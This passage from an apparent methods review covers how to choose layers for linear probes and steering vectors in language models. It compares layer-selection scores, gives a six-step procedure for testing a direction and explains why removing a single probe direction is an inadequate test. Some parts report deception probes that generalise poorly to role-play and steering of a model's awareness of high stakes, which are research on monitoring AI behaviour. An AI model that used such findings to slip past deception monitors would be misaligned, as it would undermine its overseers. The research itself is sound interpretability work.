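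Robertson and colleagues restricted an automatic search over layers and strengths to the 15 layers with the highest scores. This cut the average number of trials needed to reach 95% of the best result from 13.7 to 8.2 across 20 behaviours and three models. Final quality was about the same on average, but it clearly fell in 8 of the 60 combinations of model and behaviour, by up to 10.8 points out of 100. Most of these failures occurred when agreement at the end of the prompt had little relation to agreement in the responses, which supplied the steering vectors. Researchers can check for this before steering.

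*TopoSteer* scores each layer by how widely the differences are spread. It puts every coordinate on a common scale, treats each difference as a point, and connects the points with the shortest possible network of straight lines between them, called a minimum spanning tree. The score is the total length of the lines, and the method picks the layer with the highest score. This requires calculating the distances between all pairs of points, but no further runs of the model.

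The table gives the average probability of the wanted answer when the researchers steered five models at one layer. LayerNavigator is an earlier method that combines separation with agreement.

| How they chose the layer | Probability of the wanted answer |
|---|---|
| No steering | 75.3% |
| Separation between the two classes | 76.5% |
| At random | 76.6% |
| LayerNavigator | 77.7% |
| *TopoSteer* | 78.0% |
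| *TopoSteer*, differences scaled to length 1 | 79.2% |

Most of the last row's lead comes from one model, Qwen2.5-3B. Without that model, the last three methods all score about 81%, and random layers score about 80%.

These results are hard to reconcile with the other methods. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2 − 2cos, so the version in the last row ranks layers higher when neighbouring differences have low cosines, whereas Robertson and colleagues prefer layers where the cosines are high. Separation also did no better than chance here, although d′ worked well for Hundia and colleagues, possibly because *TopoSteer* used the same multiplier at every layer, while Hundia and colleagues tuned it for each layer.

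Until someone compares these scores under the same conditions, it is safest to use them only to shorten a sweep. Testing layers on labelled examples also need not take long. In *TopoSteer*'s own comparison, a method that does this reached 81.3% and took 16 minutes for all six tasks, while *TopoSteer* reached 78.9% and took 8 minutes.

### A different layer for each input

A sweep finds the layer that works best on average, but individual inputs may respond better at other layers. In *Where to Steer*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) measured for each question how quickly the log-odds of the wanted answer rose with steering strength. The best layer for a question was on average 3.8 layers from the best fixed layer in the 32-layer Llama-2-7B-Chat, and 6.5 layers away in the 40-layer Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. Steering each question at its own best layer would have increased the average effect by 55% in the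 Llama model and 86% in the Qwen model.

The best layer for a new question isn't known in advance, so Gadgil and colleagues trained a small network to predict it from the question's text, after testing every layer on 400 training questions per behaviour. On new questions, using the predicted layer increased the effect over a fixed layer by 19% in Llama and 12% in Qwen. The improvement remained when the prompts included text encouraging or discouraging the behaviour. But the network missed much of the possible gain, and changing the vector helped more than changing the layer. In Llama, predicting the layer for each question raised the effect from 1.26 to 1.50, while predicting a new vector for each question at a fixed layer raised it to 2.10.

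### A procedure for testing a direction

A good score at the chosen layer doesn't show what the direction represents or whether the model uses it. The following steps test the five kinds of stability separately.

1. Estimate the direction at every layer, and plot the validation score against relative depth. If several layers are nearly tied, report the whole range. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, takes the earliest layer within 0.5 points of the maximum. Without such a rule, different training runs of one network had their "best" layer at different depths, and removing the direction cost 12 to 14% of accuracy at one of these layers and nothing at the other.

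2. Split the training examples in half, estimate the direction from each half, and take the cosine between the two. Repeat this for several random splits. If the cosine is low, collect more examples before interpreting any change between layers.

3. Compare the difference in means with the direction of a logistic probe. If both classify well but point in different directions, keep both and test them separately, because the better classifier may be worse at steering.

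4. Compare neighbouring layers, using different examples at each. Take the cosine before and after applying a rotation fitted on other concepts, to see how much of the change all concepts share.

5. Test the direction on new wording and in new contexts, without refitting it. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* trained probes for deception that had an AUC of up to 1.000 on similar examples. On role-play scenarios in which the answers themselves were honest or deceptive, the best probe reached only 0.706. For truth directions, include prompts that tell the model to lie, since late directions can reverse. Also run the probe on word counts, shuffled labels and an untrained network. Jeon and colleagues found that untrained networks matched or beat trained ones for half of their models on sleep and emotion tasks.

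6. Steer with the direction and with at least 19 random vectors of the same length at the same layer. If the real vector has a larger effect than all 19, the probability of this happening by chance is at most 1 in 20. Allow the random vectors the same choice of strengths. Many random directions barely vary in real activations, so a stricter control uses only those along which the activations vary about as much as along the real one.

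The last step should measure the behaviour that matters. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, steering shifted a model's judgement of low-stakes conversations by 1.34 times the normal gap between low and high stakes. But when the model wrote replies under the same steering, a second model's rating of how strongly they showed the behaviour rose only from 1.7 to 2.4 out of 10.

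### Why removing one direction is not enough

Researchers often remove a probe's direction from the activations to test whether the model needs the information the probe detects. If performance falls, they conclude that the model needs it. Jiang trained small networks on tasks such as deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, and removed the probe's direction at one layer. A newly trained probe recovered the original accuracy in every case checked. For one network, probe accuracy was 98.7% before the removal and 98.8% after.

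Suppose a layer stores a value y twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first number. Removing the probe's direction leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read y from the second number. If later layers use the first number, performance will collapse even though the layer still contains y. If they use the second, performance won't change even though the model needs y. The effect on performance therefore doesn't show whether the model needs y.

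For a stronger test, the researcher fits a probe, removes its direction, fits another to what remains, and repeats this until no linear probe does better than chance. Removing all these directions while the model runs tests whether the model can work without any information that a linear probe could read at that layer. As a control, the researcher removes the same number of random directions.

Removing the whole set of directions instead of just one reversed the conclusion in Jiang's experiments. On the bit-string task and another that tracks permutations, removing one direction lowered accuracy by at most 5%. Removing the whole set eliminated 78 to 98% of the accuracy above chance in nine of ten cases, while removing random sets eliminated at most 4%. On the bit-string task, the fine-tuned language models Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M lost 71% and 89% after removal of the whole set, and less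 than 3% after removal of random sets.

The stronger test can require removing so many directions that removing the same number of random ones also harms performance. On a task that tracks nested brackets, removing 100 random directions from layers of width 128 reduced performance by 31 to 64%, so Jiang compared sets of 32 instead. In the two language models, removing 256 directions often did not bring the probes down to chance. A network could also still hold the information in a form that no linear probe detects. A researcher who removes only one direction should at least refit the probe. If the probe recovers, the drop in performance measures the model's sensitivity to that direction, not its dependence on the concept.

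### When to use several layers

Combining layers can improve a probe and makes the exact choice of layer less important. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* combined five layers to detect false answers, which worked better than using only the last layer in all nine conditions. Using three or seven layers instead changed the result by at most 0.002.

Averaging directions from different layers is risky because they rotate from layer to layer. If five layers have perpendicular directions, the average has a cosine of only 1/√5, or 0.45, with each of them, and opposite directions cancel. Averaging over adjacent layers is safer. If a direction turns independently at each layer, with a cosine of 0.89 between adjacent layers, the average over five layers has a cosine of 0.88 to 0.95 with each. For layers further apart, the researcher should first rotate all the directions into the coordinates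 of one layer. To read a concept from the activations, it is simpler to compute a score with each layer's own direction, put the scores on a common scale, and average those.

For steering, each layer should likewise receive its own vector. Steering at several layers is worth trying if the effect of a single vector fades before the output, or if a vector strong enough to work makes the text incoherent. But the vectors add up in the residual stream. With the same cosine similarity of 0.89 between adjacent layers, five vectors of equal length sum to about 4.6 times the length of one, so a fair comparison with a single layer should divide each vector's strength by about 4.6. A comparison between two sets of layers should also match their number and depth, as in Henry's corrected control.

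Using more layers does not always help. In *TopoSteer*, the probability of the wanted answer for Llama-3B was 73% with one layer, 81% with two, and 80% with three. For Qwen-7B, it stayed near 86% throughout.

### Choosing for reading and for steering

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* chose layers for the two purposes separately in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers:

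| Behaviour | Best layer for reading | Best five layers for steering |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 12 | 11–15 |
| Awareness of high stakes | 20 | 6–10 |
| Agreeing with a mistaken user | 19 | 6–10 |

Here the best steering layers came before the best reading layer in two cases. The order can also be reversed, as in Billa's tasks, where probes read the answers from the first layer but steering worked only in the last quarter of the network.

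Testing every layer takes little compute when the goal is to read a concept from the model, so there is no reason to assume that a middle layer is best. In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026), the first or second layer after the embeddings was best in five of eight cases, because particular words signalled the bias. The last layer was never best. The researcher should choose by cross-validation and give more weight to performance on examples from new contexts than to small differences on familiar ones. If two layers perform equally well, the earlier one is preferable because a probe there is less likely to pick up the model's upcoming answer instead of the concept.

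Probe accuracy is a poor guide to which layer to steer. To make the model produce a particular word, the researcher should start in the last quarter of the network, leaving out the final layer. For a broader behaviour, it is reasonable to start with the three layers with the highest d′ and a few others spread between a quarter and three quarters of the depth. The researcher should then test each layer at several steering strengths, scaled to the length of the activation vectors, and check whether the generated text shows the behaviour and stays coherent.
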